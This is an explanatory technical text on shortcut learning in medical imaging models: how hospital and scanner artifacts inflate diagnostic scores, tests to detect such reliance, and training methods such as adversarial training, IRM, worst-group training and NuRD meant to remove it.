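The easiest test needs only a table of each patient's diagnosis and details such as hospital, department and scanner. Developers train a simple model to predict the disease from these details and measure its AUC on unseen patients. In the two-hospital data, predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.80, so any network that recognises the hospital can use it to predict the disease.

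In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) used networks to predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The data came from 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight Swedish hospitals. They also tested a separate model given only details of the ECG machine, such as its location and software version. Its AUC was 0.495, about the same as guessing, so recognising the machine by these details would not have helped the networks.

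A result near 0.5 rules out only the recorded details. To look for unrecorded traces, developers can cover the lungs on every X-ray and train a network on the borders. In the two-hospital data, only the marker would remain, and the AUC would again be 0.80. The borders of real X-rays also show shoulders and arms, though, which patients too ill to stand hold differently. A network trained on borders may therefore detect both illness and the hospital.

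Nyström and colleagues also checked whether their networks' predictions merely reflected age and sex, which doctors already know. Training one network to predict age before training it on heart attacks had raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.85. The researchers then gave a second model the patient's age and sex along with the network's prediction. The second model's AUC was 0.850 when the network had the age training and 0.814 when it didn't, so most of the gain remained. Developers can run the same check for the hospital by combining it with the predictions of each of two competing models and seeing whether the better model keeps its advantage.

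### Comparing scores within and across hospitals

Developers can compare a trained model's AUC on all test patients with its AUC within each hospital. For the two-hospital model, these are 0.914 and 0.80. The difference comes from ranking hospital A's patients above hospital B's.

This gain need not come from an artifact, since one hospital's patients may look sicker, as Mount Sinai's probably did. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis gives a further clue. The two-hospital model gives healthy patients an average risk of 26% at A and 1% at B, even though the patch is equally common in both groups. In real data, patients without pneumonia at one hospital may have other illnesses that resemble it, so a difference like this would still need an explanation.

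A small gap between the pooled and within-hospital scores doesn't rule out shortcuts either. If a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner's trace also raises the AUC within that hospital. The comparison can also be imprecise, since with only ten sick patients at B, the standard error of B's AUC is about 0.06.

### Finding the hospital in the representation

Another test is to predict the hospital from the model's representation, which requires hospital labels and access to the network's internal numbers. This test shows what information the final step could use, but the diagnosis may hardly depend on that information, as the experiment on UNI showed. The robustness index compares how much hospital and disease influence the arrangement of a representation, but it doesn't examine the final step either.

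Some tests of this kind raise false alarms. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, applied 12 detection methods to artificial representations in which they had planted group differences of known size. Three methods flagged every dataset, even when there was no difference. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but also missed weak signals. Only five methods flagged the smallest planted difference, presumably including the three that flagged every dataset.

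Even when a test correctly detects hospital artifacts, they may not explain a model's poor performance. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues could identify the source of a mammogram almost perfectly, and their models got worse on one dataset as they added training data from others. They attributed the decline mainly to general differences between the datasets, which made the added images unrepresentative of the original ones.

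### Heatmaps and edited images

Heatmaps like the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study require only the model and some images. They can reveal obvious problems, such as a bright spot over a corner marker. But people usually inspect them one image at a time and have to recognise the clue themselves. If the model relies on a faint change in contrast across the lungs, the heatmap highlights the lungs, just as it would for real signs of disease.

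*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* proposes a method called OSCAR that compares heatmaps from three models over a whole dataset. One is the model under suspicion, one learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, and one learns to predict the suspected trait, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR then works as follows:

1. Divide each image into regions and rank them by their average importance to each model.
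2. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
3. Measure how closely the suspect model's ranking matches that of the trait model, and whether the match remains after allowing for the balanced model's ranking.

In tests on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, the correlations changed with the strength of the link between trait and label in the training data. The method doesn't require anyone to see the clue, but it does need enough data to train a balanced model. Similar rankings also don't prove that two models use the same feature within a region.

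Editing the image gives more direct evidence. Erasing the marker from an X-ray that also shows the cloudy patch lowers the two-hospital model's prediction from 72.7% to 3.9%. The patient hasn't changed, so the model must be using the marker. The edit must preserve the signs of disease and not create a new oddity, such as a black square where the letter was. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by also swapping random patches of the same size.

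Editing an image tests only the feature someone thought to change. If a model uses both a marker and image contrast, removing the marker may barely change an extreme prediction. Editing works best for localised artifacts. It is much harder for stains and scanner settings, which affect every part of an image.

### Keeping each hospital in one part of the data

Developers who have data from several hospitals can train the model on patients from some hospitals and test it on patients from the others. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with ordinary random splits for six types of cancer in TCGA, the public archive of tissue slides.

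The first test was whether a network could recognise the site that had submitted a slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for a type of kidney cancer. Clinical details such as age and tumour stage identified the site with an average AUC of only 0.623, so differences between patients probably explain little of the network's accuracy. Colour normalisation, which makes the colours of different slides more alike, reduced that accuracy only modestly. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type and every method of normalisation, including two that converted the slides to greyscale.

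The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours. They used threefold cross-validation, which divides the data into three parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other two. In the ordinary version, slides from one site could appear in all three parts, while the site-preserving version kept all of a site's slides in a single part.

Assigning sites at random could put nearly all patients with a rare mutation into one part. Howard and colleagues therefore used quadratic programming, a method for minimising a sum of squared terms. If n is the number of patients with outcome c in part k, and N is the total number with that outcome, the aim amounts to choosing the assignment of sites that minimises

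Σ (n_kc − N_c / 3)².

This produced splits as balanced as the ordinary ones for 32 of the 58 features. Seven features had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, which had fewer sites.

The AUC fell by 0.069 on average when the sites stayed together. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. These are some of the larger drops:

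| Feature | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, sites kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance dropped much less for features that pathologists can see on a slide. The researchers found no difference for tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and little for distinguishing two main types of breast cancer. Some mutations also remained detectable, including BRAF in colorectal cancer.

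The ancestry result probably arose because the networks learned to recognise slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Consistent with this, they wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago's patients of European ancestry more often under the ordinary split than under the site-preserving split.

Keeping all of a site's data in either the training set or the test set prevents the model from raising its test score by recognising a familiar site. The model can still learn shortcuts, and sites with the same scanner may still share artifacts. The new score can also be too low because, as Howard and colleagues note, the split can hide a real biological association that occurs at only one site. For rare mutations, some changes in AUC may be due to chance.

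### Withholding one diagnosis from a centre

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) test whether a network uses a shortcut they have put in its training data. They train one network on no images from a chosen centre, and another on images of only one disease from that centre. If the second network learns to associate the centre's traces with that disease, it should make more errors than the first on the centre's other disease, despite having trained on more data from that centre.

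In their worked example, networks had to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in TCGA images. Both networks trained on images of both cancers from two other centres. The second also saw squamous images from a centre called Asterand. Both then classified the same Asterand test images:

| Asterand images misclassified | No Asterand images in training | Only squamous Asterand images in training |
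|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma | 48 of 256 | 198 of 256 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 149 of 257 | 2 of 257 |

The test's measure, the Deceptive Signal, is

S = (change in error rate for the withheld class) − (average change for the classes shown).

The signal can range from −2 to 2, and 0 means the errors on both kinds of class changed equally. Here the error rate rose by about 0.58 for adenocarcinoma and fell by about 0.57 for squamous carcinoma, which gives a signal of 1.15. About half of this comes from fewer errors on squamous carcinoma, the class the network had seen. That half is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the extra images could also have taught the network what squamous carcinoma looks like on Asterand's slides.

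Errors on adenocarcinoma may also have risen because adding only squamous images made squamous cancer more common in the training data, which could lead a network to diagnose it more often at every centre. Testing the network on adenocarcinoma images from the other centres would help separate the two explanations, but the test sets contained only images from the target centre.

The signal varies between networks and between diseases. With Johns Hopkins as the target, it averaged 1.00 for EfficientNet, 0.65 for ResNet and 0.88 for DenseNet, three common network designs, when the networks were given one of the cancers from there. When they were given only the other cancer, it averaged 0.35, 0.30 and 0.33. Part of this difference comes from the formula. Error rates must be between 0 and 1, so the first networks' errors limit how large the signal can get. For EfficientNet, the maximum was about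 1.36 in one direction and 0.64 in the other. The published signal of 1.15 for ResNet at Asterand also looks wrong, because the error rates in the same row give 0.37.

The test retrains the network on altered data, so it measures how readily a network design learns a centre's artifacts, not how much an already trained model depends on them. It also requires centre labels and several training runs.

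### Varying how strongly a trait is encoded

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) made a trait easier or harder to recover from a model's representation and measured whether its errors changed as a result. Their main example was age in networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Because a network that uses age isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, they looked for an effect on fairness, measured by how much the error rates among sick and healthy patients changed with age.

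Each network had a second output that predicted age. A scaling factor determined whether training this output added age information to the shared representation or removed it. Training with 25 scaling factors and five random seeds for each produced 125 networks. A simple model was then trained to predict age from each network's frozen representation. The smaller its average error in years, the more information about age the representation contained.

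They repeated the experiment on three versions of the training data. A negative correlation below means that networks with less age information were fairer.

| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Patients with fluid 11 years older on average | −0.67 |
| Ages balanced | No significant correlation |

The experiment also shows that finding a trait in a model's representation isn't enough to show that the model relies on it. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, compared with 47% per decade after training on data with the larger age gap.

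The result was less clear for a model that predicted skin conditions. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied greatly with age. Yet changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness (the correlation was −0.18). Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the variation in performance. A weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation was close to the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

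Developers could run the same test with the hospital in place of age and check whether the difference between hospitals' error rates changes. The test works only if the scaling factor changes how much information the representation contains, and if every group has enough patients for a stable estimate. It can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Testing at an outside hospital

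Testing on labelled patients from an outside hospital is the most direct way to measure how well a model works there, but it doesn't show why. A model can do well by using a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, as DeGrave and colleagues showed for COVID-19, or do poorly for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

The choice of measure also matters, because AUC can stay high while a classifier fails at a fixed decision threshold. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) took classifiers built on four foundation models and tested them at a second hospital. The AUCs for classifying slides as benign, atypical or malignant fell only from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. But with the decision threshold fixed in advance, the share of benign slides that the classifiers correctly cleared fell from about half to between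 0% and 7%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes the opposite failure, in which a network trained on NIH data found only 0.1% of positive cases in another collection. In that study, the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network design.

### Other reasons for a drop at a new hospital

Patients at the new hospital may be harder or easier to diagnose. Nyström and colleagues' networks had higher AUCs when trained and tested on an older ECG database, even without extra pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because most of those ECGs date from the 1990s, when doctors could detect only larger heart attacks, which are easier to see on an ECG. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates difficulty from the effect of the move by comparing a transferred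 model with the best possible model for the new population. At the hospital where the marker is unrelated to pneumonia, the two-hospital model has an AUC of 0.65 and the best local model has 0.80. If both had 0.65, the cause would be that the patients are hard to rank, not the artifact.

A change in prevalence alone affects calibration but not the AUC. Without local diagnoses, such a change is hard to distinguish from a change in the images. If a new hospital puts A's marker on every X-ray and 10% of its patients have pneumonia, the two-hospital model predicts an average risk of 29.5%. Someone who saw only the predictions might conclude that pneumonia was common there. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), correcting for prevalence when the images have changed can severely worsen calibration.

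Differences in labels can lower or raise a model's score. *Merlin* (2024), which describes a model for CT scans, attributes a drop in performance at one outside site partly to how radiologists there interpret and report findings, and a drop at another mainly to scanners. In the breast study by Hernandez and colleagues, one distinction was easier at the new hospital, where the classifiers separated atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells, from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96. A pathologist had chosen slides there that each contained a single type of lesion, while many training slides contained several types and were labeled only with the most severe.

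Image quality can also reduce accuracy even when a model uses no shortcut. Hernandez and colleagues blame image acquisition for the benign slides that their classifiers could no longer identify as benign. A difference in prevalence can't directly explain that failure, since the measure counts only benign slides.

### Dividing a drop among its causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method for dividing a rise in average loss into parts. It compares patients from the two hospitals whose inputs are similar. Call the training data P, the new hospital's data Q, and the similar patients S. For each input x, such as an image or a row in a health record, R_P(x) is the model's average loss for that input in the training data, and R_Q(x) is its average loss at the new hospital. The total rise is the sum of three differences:

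- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the loss from inputs that were already hard in training and are more common among the similar patients;
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the loss from a changed relation between input and disease;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the loss from inputs that are common at the new hospital but were rare or absent in training.

Here E_S means an average over the similar patients, and likewise for P and Q. In practice, developers take these steps:

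1. Measure the average loss on labelled patients from both hospitals.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the input which hospital a patient came from.
3. With equal numbers from each hospital, weight each training patient by the classifier's probability that the patient came from the new hospital, and each new patient by the probability of the reverse. Patients who could have come from either count most.
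4. Calculate the weighted average losses and take the differences.

We can apply the formula exactly to the two-hospital model at the hospital where half the X-rays have the marker, regardless of disease. The model's log loss rises from 0.268 to 0.611.

| Source of the rise | Change in log loss |
|---|---|
| More inputs that were already hard | −0.001 |
| Changed relation between input and disease | +0.316 |
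| Inputs that were rare in training | +0.029 |

More than 90% of the rise comes from the changed relation. Of patients with both marker and patch, 72.7% had pneumonia in training, compared with 50.8% here. But a change in prevalence or in the definition of pneumonia would also appear in this row, so a large value doesn't prove that the model used an artifact. In this example we can check further by ignoring the marker. Of all patients with the patch, 50.8% have pneumonia in both datasets, so the relation between the patch and pneumonia has not changed.

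Cai and colleagues show how the division can guide repairs. Their models used census data to predict whether people had a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the loss came from a change in how the inputs related to employment, because the researchers had left out education, which differs between the states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the loss came mainly from unfamiliar inputs. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

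The method is hard to use on whole images from hospitals with strong signatures, because almost no patients count as similar if the classifier can tell which hospital almost every X-ray came from. Developers can compare recorded variables or a representation instead, but the result then depends on what information these contain.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide the change in performance among the parts of a causal graph. They estimate performance with each combination of parts changed, then average each part's effect over all orders in which the changes could happen, which gives its Shapley value. The graph has to come from outside the data. In one of their examples, the change in error is exactly the same whether the label causes the input x and the label shifts, or x causes the label and x shifts.

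Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used Shapley values to attribute performance loss in models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Differences in how the scans were made contributed most to the loss in comparisons between imaging centres (6.5 percentage points on average), while differences in labelling contributed most in comparisons between the experts who had drawn the outlines (7.4 points). The standard deviations were about 9 points in both cases, so the main cause could differ from one comparison to the next. An average can also hide a large loss in a small group of patients, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for such groups before looking for the variables responsible.

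### A model that transferred well between two hospitals

*Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records of Two Hospitals* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tests models trained to recognise heart failure from doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and medications. The study used 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. A model trained at Massachusetts General had an AUC of 0.927 at Beth Israel, and one trained at Beth Israel had an AUC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General. A model trained and tested on notes from both hospitals also had an AUC of 0.968.

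A model had little to gain here from using the hospital as a predictor. About 30% of the notes from Massachusetts General and 32% of those from Beth Israel recorded heart failure, so the hospital alone would give an AUC of only 0.51. The task was also easy, because the label recorded whether the note's author had affirmed the diagnosis. The terms "CHF" and "congestive heart failure" were the strongest predictors of a positive label, while "CHF father" counted towards a negative one. The same group of annotators labelled the notes using the same rules, which reduced the risk that the diagnosis meant different things at the two hospitals.

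Some errors still came from standard text, such as preoperative instructions telling patients to inform their doctor if they had heart failure. The model had transferred well between these two hospitals, but it could raise many false alarms at a hospital that put this text in every note.

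## Training methods meant to remove the reliance

Balancing changes how much each patient counts in training, but the goal is still the lowest average error. Other methods change that goal so that training can reject a model for relying on the hospital, even if its average error is low. They all need information beyond images and diagnoses, such as hospital labels, data from several environments, a part of the image that shows no disease, or a causal graph.

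### Hiding the hospital from the representation

If a representation contains no trace of the hospital, the final step cannot use one. Adversarial training tries to achieve this with two classifiers that work from the same representation. One predicts the disease, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the hospital. In the form that Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, give for any unwanted trait, the network minimises

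L_disease − λ · L_hospital.

Each L is a log loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adversary learns to make L_hospital small, while the network changes the representation to make it large. Training requires a record of each patient's hospital, but using the finished model does not.

If adversarial training fully succeeded, the representation would be independent of the hospital. When prevalence differs, this would require discarding features that help detect pneumonia. Suppose a feature appears in a share s of sick patients and a share f of healthy ones at both hospitals. It appears in 0.40s + 0.60f of all patients at hospital A, where 40% have pneumonia, and in 0.01s + 0.99f at hospital B, where 1% do. These are equal only if s = f, in which case the feature carries no information about pneumonia. The cloudy patch appears in 44% of X-rays at A and 21% at B, so an adversary can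 use it to guess the hospital, and the penalty pushes the network to discard it.

The network could keep some information about pneumonia by treating the hospitals differently. For example, it could flag every X-ray with a cloudy patch at A, and at B flag those with cloudy patches plus enough others to reach 44% of B's X-rays. It would then flag about 44% of B's healthy patients instead of 20%. But to do this it would have to recognise the hospital, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

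The solution is to require independence only within each disease class:

p(r | y, hospital) = p(r | y),

where r is the representation. The cloudy patch meets this condition, because it appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Developers can train separate adversaries on the sick and the healthy, or balance the data first, after which full independence no longer conflicts with predicting the disease. Either way, they need enough patients of each class at each hospital, and B has only ten sick ones. The condition also rules out useful features if the disease itself looks different at the two hospitals, for instance because one sees patients at an earlier stage.

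### Invariant risk minimization

Adversarial training treats every difference between hospitals as suspect. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look instead for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Their method, IRM, seeks a representation Φ for which one final step w is the best choice everywhere:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

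R_e is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the requirement with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the model's output in log-odds, and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss at some hospital, the slope of that hospital's loss with respect to w isn't zero, and the penalty rises.

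Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so no model that used only shape could exceed 75% accuracy. The colour did not match the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
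|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The two labels were equally common in every environment here, which isn't true of hospitals A and B. A patient with the cloudy patch has a 72.7% risk of pneumonia at A and a 3.9% risk at B, so no single final step based on the patch is best at both. A model that uses only the patch has a penalty of about 0.015 at each hospital, before multiplying by λ. The model that also uses the marker gives the correct risks at both, so it has zero penalty and the lowest possible loss, and IRM selects the shortcut whatever the value of λ. Puli and colleagues make a similar point that a model can learn a separate rule for each environment when their images do not overlap.

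IRM is better suited to artifacts that vary within each hospital. Say 20% of patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia. At the first, a portable machine takes 80% of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. At the second, it takes 90% and 10%. The machine's trace on the image then predicts pneumonia better at the second hospital, so IRM would penalize a model for relying on it. Developers would need to know which hospital each image came from, but they wouldn't need to know about the machine.

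Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, given enough sufficiently different training environments, a linear model that is stable across them is stable in every environment. The number of training environments must exceed d − r + d/r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent directions it keeps). With 100 dimensions and a rank of 10, that means more than 100 hospitals. Two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

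*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a linear setting in which prevalence is the same in every environment and each image combines features that have a stable relation to the label and features that do not. In this setting, IRM's best solution ignores the unstable features only if there are more environments than unstable features.

With too few training hospitals, a combination of artifacts can look stable even when each artifact varies. Suppose a scanner artifact is on average 1 unit higher in sick patients than in healthy ones at one hospital, and a border artifact is 3 units higher. At a second hospital the differences are 3 and 1, and the noise is equal throughout. The sum of the two artifacts is 4 units higher in sick patients at both hospitals, so it passes a test for stability across them. At a third hospital, where both differences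 are −1, the sum is 2 units lower in sick patients, and a model that relies on it would make the wrong prediction more often than the right one. Real images may contain far more artifacts than a study has hospitals.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is ideal for nearly all training patients and incurs almost no penalty. It behaves almost exactly like a model from standard training in any environment far enough from the training ones. If the links between artifacts and label are reversed strongly enough there, it gets more than about 97% of cases wrong. The proof shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but doesn't show that training would find it. The same problems affect several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

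Whether these methods help also depends on how the labels were made. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation from image to label is often already stable, and standard training has a good chance of working. They expect a search for stable features to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy. But in that case, if disease rates differ between hospitals, IRM's requirement can exclude real signs of disease.

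### Worst-group training

Worst-group training, also called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over models the maximum over groups g of E[loss | g].

The groups usually combine hospital and disease status, so developers need to know both for every training patient. The average loss on any mixture of these groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. The worst-group loss is therefore an upper limit on the average loss at any new hospital whose patients resemble such a mixture, however common the disease is there and however often the hospital uses markers.

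For hospitals A and B, the best solution predicts a risk of 80% for patients with the cloudy patch and 20% for those without it, regardless of the marker. All four groups then have a log loss of 0.50 and an accuracy of 80%, whereas the original two-hospital model misses every pneumonia patient at B. The 80% and 20% risks would be correct if half of all patients had pneumonia, so they would need to be recalibrated before doctors used them.

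Grouping the data by hospital alone would not help. The model that uses the marker already has the lowest possible loss at each hospital, so it has the lowest maximum loss too. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that minimising the largest loss across environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their losses. Reweighting whole hospitals leaves the marker as informative as before.

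Worst-group training can fail with large networks, because they can memorise every training patient, including the ten with pneumonia at B. All the training losses then approach zero, so the worst group's loss gives no useful signal. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that plain worst-group training failed for this reason, but worked when combined with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

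The method also requires a manageable number of groups. Puli and colleagues point out that if the nuisance is a whole strip of pixels, almost every patient is a separate group, and worst-group training encourages memorisation.

### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Puli and colleagues introduced nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD) in 2021. It can use a strip of pixels as the nuisance. It also addresses a weakness of balancing, which can fail when an artifact is mixed with the signs of disease.

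NuRD first balances the data with the usual weights, p(y)/p(y | z). When z is part of an image, a network has to estimate p(y | z). If the network memorised the patients, it would give each patient's true diagnosis a probability of 1, the weights would shrink to p(y), and the spurious correlation would remain. Puli and colleagues therefore divide the patients into parts and calculate the weights for each part with a network trained on the other parts.

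The next step is to learn an "uncorrelating" representation. In the weighted data, anyone who knows this representation learns nothing more about the disease from the nuisance. The cloudiness score from the discussion of balancing fails this test. Pneumonia and hospital A's scanner each add one point, so among patients who score 1, the hospital reveals exactly who is sick. NuRD maximises

E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ · I([y, r(x)]; z),

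where r(x) is the representation and E is an average over the weighted data. I is the mutual information, which measures how much two things reveal about each other and is zero if they are independent. To estimate it, another network learns to distinguish real combinations of diagnosis, representation and nuisance from combinations with shuffled nuisances.

This penalty is stricter than the definition of "uncorrelating" because it also requires the representation to be independent of the nuisance. Puli and colleagues added this requirement because training could otherwise get stuck on representations that carry information only about the nuisance. The requirement does not conflict with predicting the disease, since the weights have already made the disease equally common for every value of the nuisance.

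Puli and colleagues prove that a predictor based on any uncorrelating representation does at least as well as one that ignores the image, on every member of the nuisance-varying family. Their main theorem assumes that one of these representations, r*, makes the others redundant, meaning that once r* and the nuisance are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the disease. Under this assumption, r* performs at least as well as all the others on every member of the family. It is also the most informative about the disease in the weighted data, which is why NuRD maximises the first term of the formula.

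The theorem assumes that such an r* exists and that the new hospital's data belong to the same nuisance-varying family as the training data. Even then, the guarantee can be weak. If an image shows only the cloudiness score, the only uncorrelating representation is a constant, so the model predicts the same risk for every patient.

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on their mixture of CheXpert and MIMIC X-rays, reversing the link between source dataset and pneumonia at test time. They used a four-pixel border around each 32-by-32 image as the nuisance because it lies outside the lungs. Training used the border separately, but the trained network needed only the ordinary image.

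| Method | Original link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with weights | 75% | 61% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |

The version in the last row balances the data by generating new X-rays instead of weighting existing ones. The weighted version of NuRD beats guessing even when the link is reversed, but the remaining gap of 14 points suggests that it did not remove all of the reliance. The border may not show every sign of which hospital took the X-ray. Puli and colleagues consider both standard training and NuRD too inaccurate here for clinical use.

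### Finding the nuisance by hiding the disease

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues use knowledge of where or how the disease appears instead of a recorded nuisance. They alter each image to hide the signs of disease, then train a network to predict the label from what remains. If the network does better than guessing, it must be using a nuisance. Its predictions can then supply the weights for NuRD.

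They tested this on enlarged hearts because results for pneumonia had been poor even with a known nuisance. The X-rays again came from CheXpert and MIMIC, this time at 224 by 224 pixels, and the test again reversed the link between collection and disease:

| How the nuisance was found | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not used (standard training) | 65.3% |
| Hospital recorded | 81.7% |
| Central region with the heart masked | 78.7% |
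| Small patches shuffled | 77.0% |
| Low frequencies removed | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 71.0% |
| Random crops | 59.9% |

Masking the heart achieved 82% of the improvement from knowing the hospital. Random crops, used as a comparison, made accuracy worse than standard training. If a damaged image still shows the disease, the weights can weaken a real sign as well as an artifact. Developers therefore need to know what to hide, which is easier for a heart than for a disease that changes the whole image.

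### Choosing stable predictors from a causal graph

For health records, developers may be able to draw a causal graph and decide from it which relations are likely to change. They could drop every variable with an unstable relation to the disease, but this can waste information. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use "graph surgery", which removes the unstable relation instead. In the nuisance-varying family, that means leaving out p_D(z | y) and predicting with the other factors:

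p(y | x, z) is proportional to p(y) · p(x | z, y).

In the cloudiness score example, dropping the unstable variable would leave only the overall prevalence to predict from. Graph surgery uses both the score and the scanner, which is enough to diagnose every patient correctly, however common pneumonia is at either hospital.

If the graph is correct and the other factors stay the same, the predictions remain valid when the link between nuisance and disease changes. But the model needs the nuisance value for every new patient, while NuRD needs it only in training. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner would have no suitable p(x | z, y). Subbaswamy and colleagues tested graph surgery on simulated data with a known graph and on real data without one. They compared it with ordinary regression and with a method that searches for a stable subset of predictors. When that method finds no such subset,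 it predicts the average for everyone.

The approach is harder to apply to images. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the things an image shows, not between its pixels, so developers would first have to extract those things.

### Early benchmarks and a comparison from 2026

In early comparisons, specialised methods did little better than standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common set of tests for methods meant to help models work in new environments, and reported in 2020 that carefully tuned standard training did about as well as the specialised methods. In 2021, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested such methods on clinical data. They found no significant gains on real medical images and only limited gains under some artificial shifts in intensive-care records.

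A February 2026 study by Müller and Berens is more favourable to the specialised methods. They trained some networks to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the nuisance, and others to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial image filter as the nuisance. The nuisance matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. They then tested the networks on data where the nuisance and the diagnosis were unrelated, and on data where the link was reversed.

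Besides adversarial training, they tried splitting the representation into z₁, which predicts the diagnosis, and z₂, which predicts the nuisance. The network minimises

L_predictions + λ · D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which compares the distances between patients in z₁ with those in z₂ and is zero only if the halves are independent. Another is an estimate of mutual information. These are some of the AUCs:

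| Method | Lung fluid, no link | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, no link | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial and balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
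| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Balancing alone achieved nearly all of the improvement on lung fluid. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 0.03 to 0.05. The more complex methods had a clearer advantage on drusen.

That distance correlation failed without balancing is consistent with the earlier argument about independence. Sex and lung fluid matched in 95% of the training patients, so two halves that predicted them well could not be independent. This argument does not explain why mutual information did well without balancing. However, mutual information took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with balancing.

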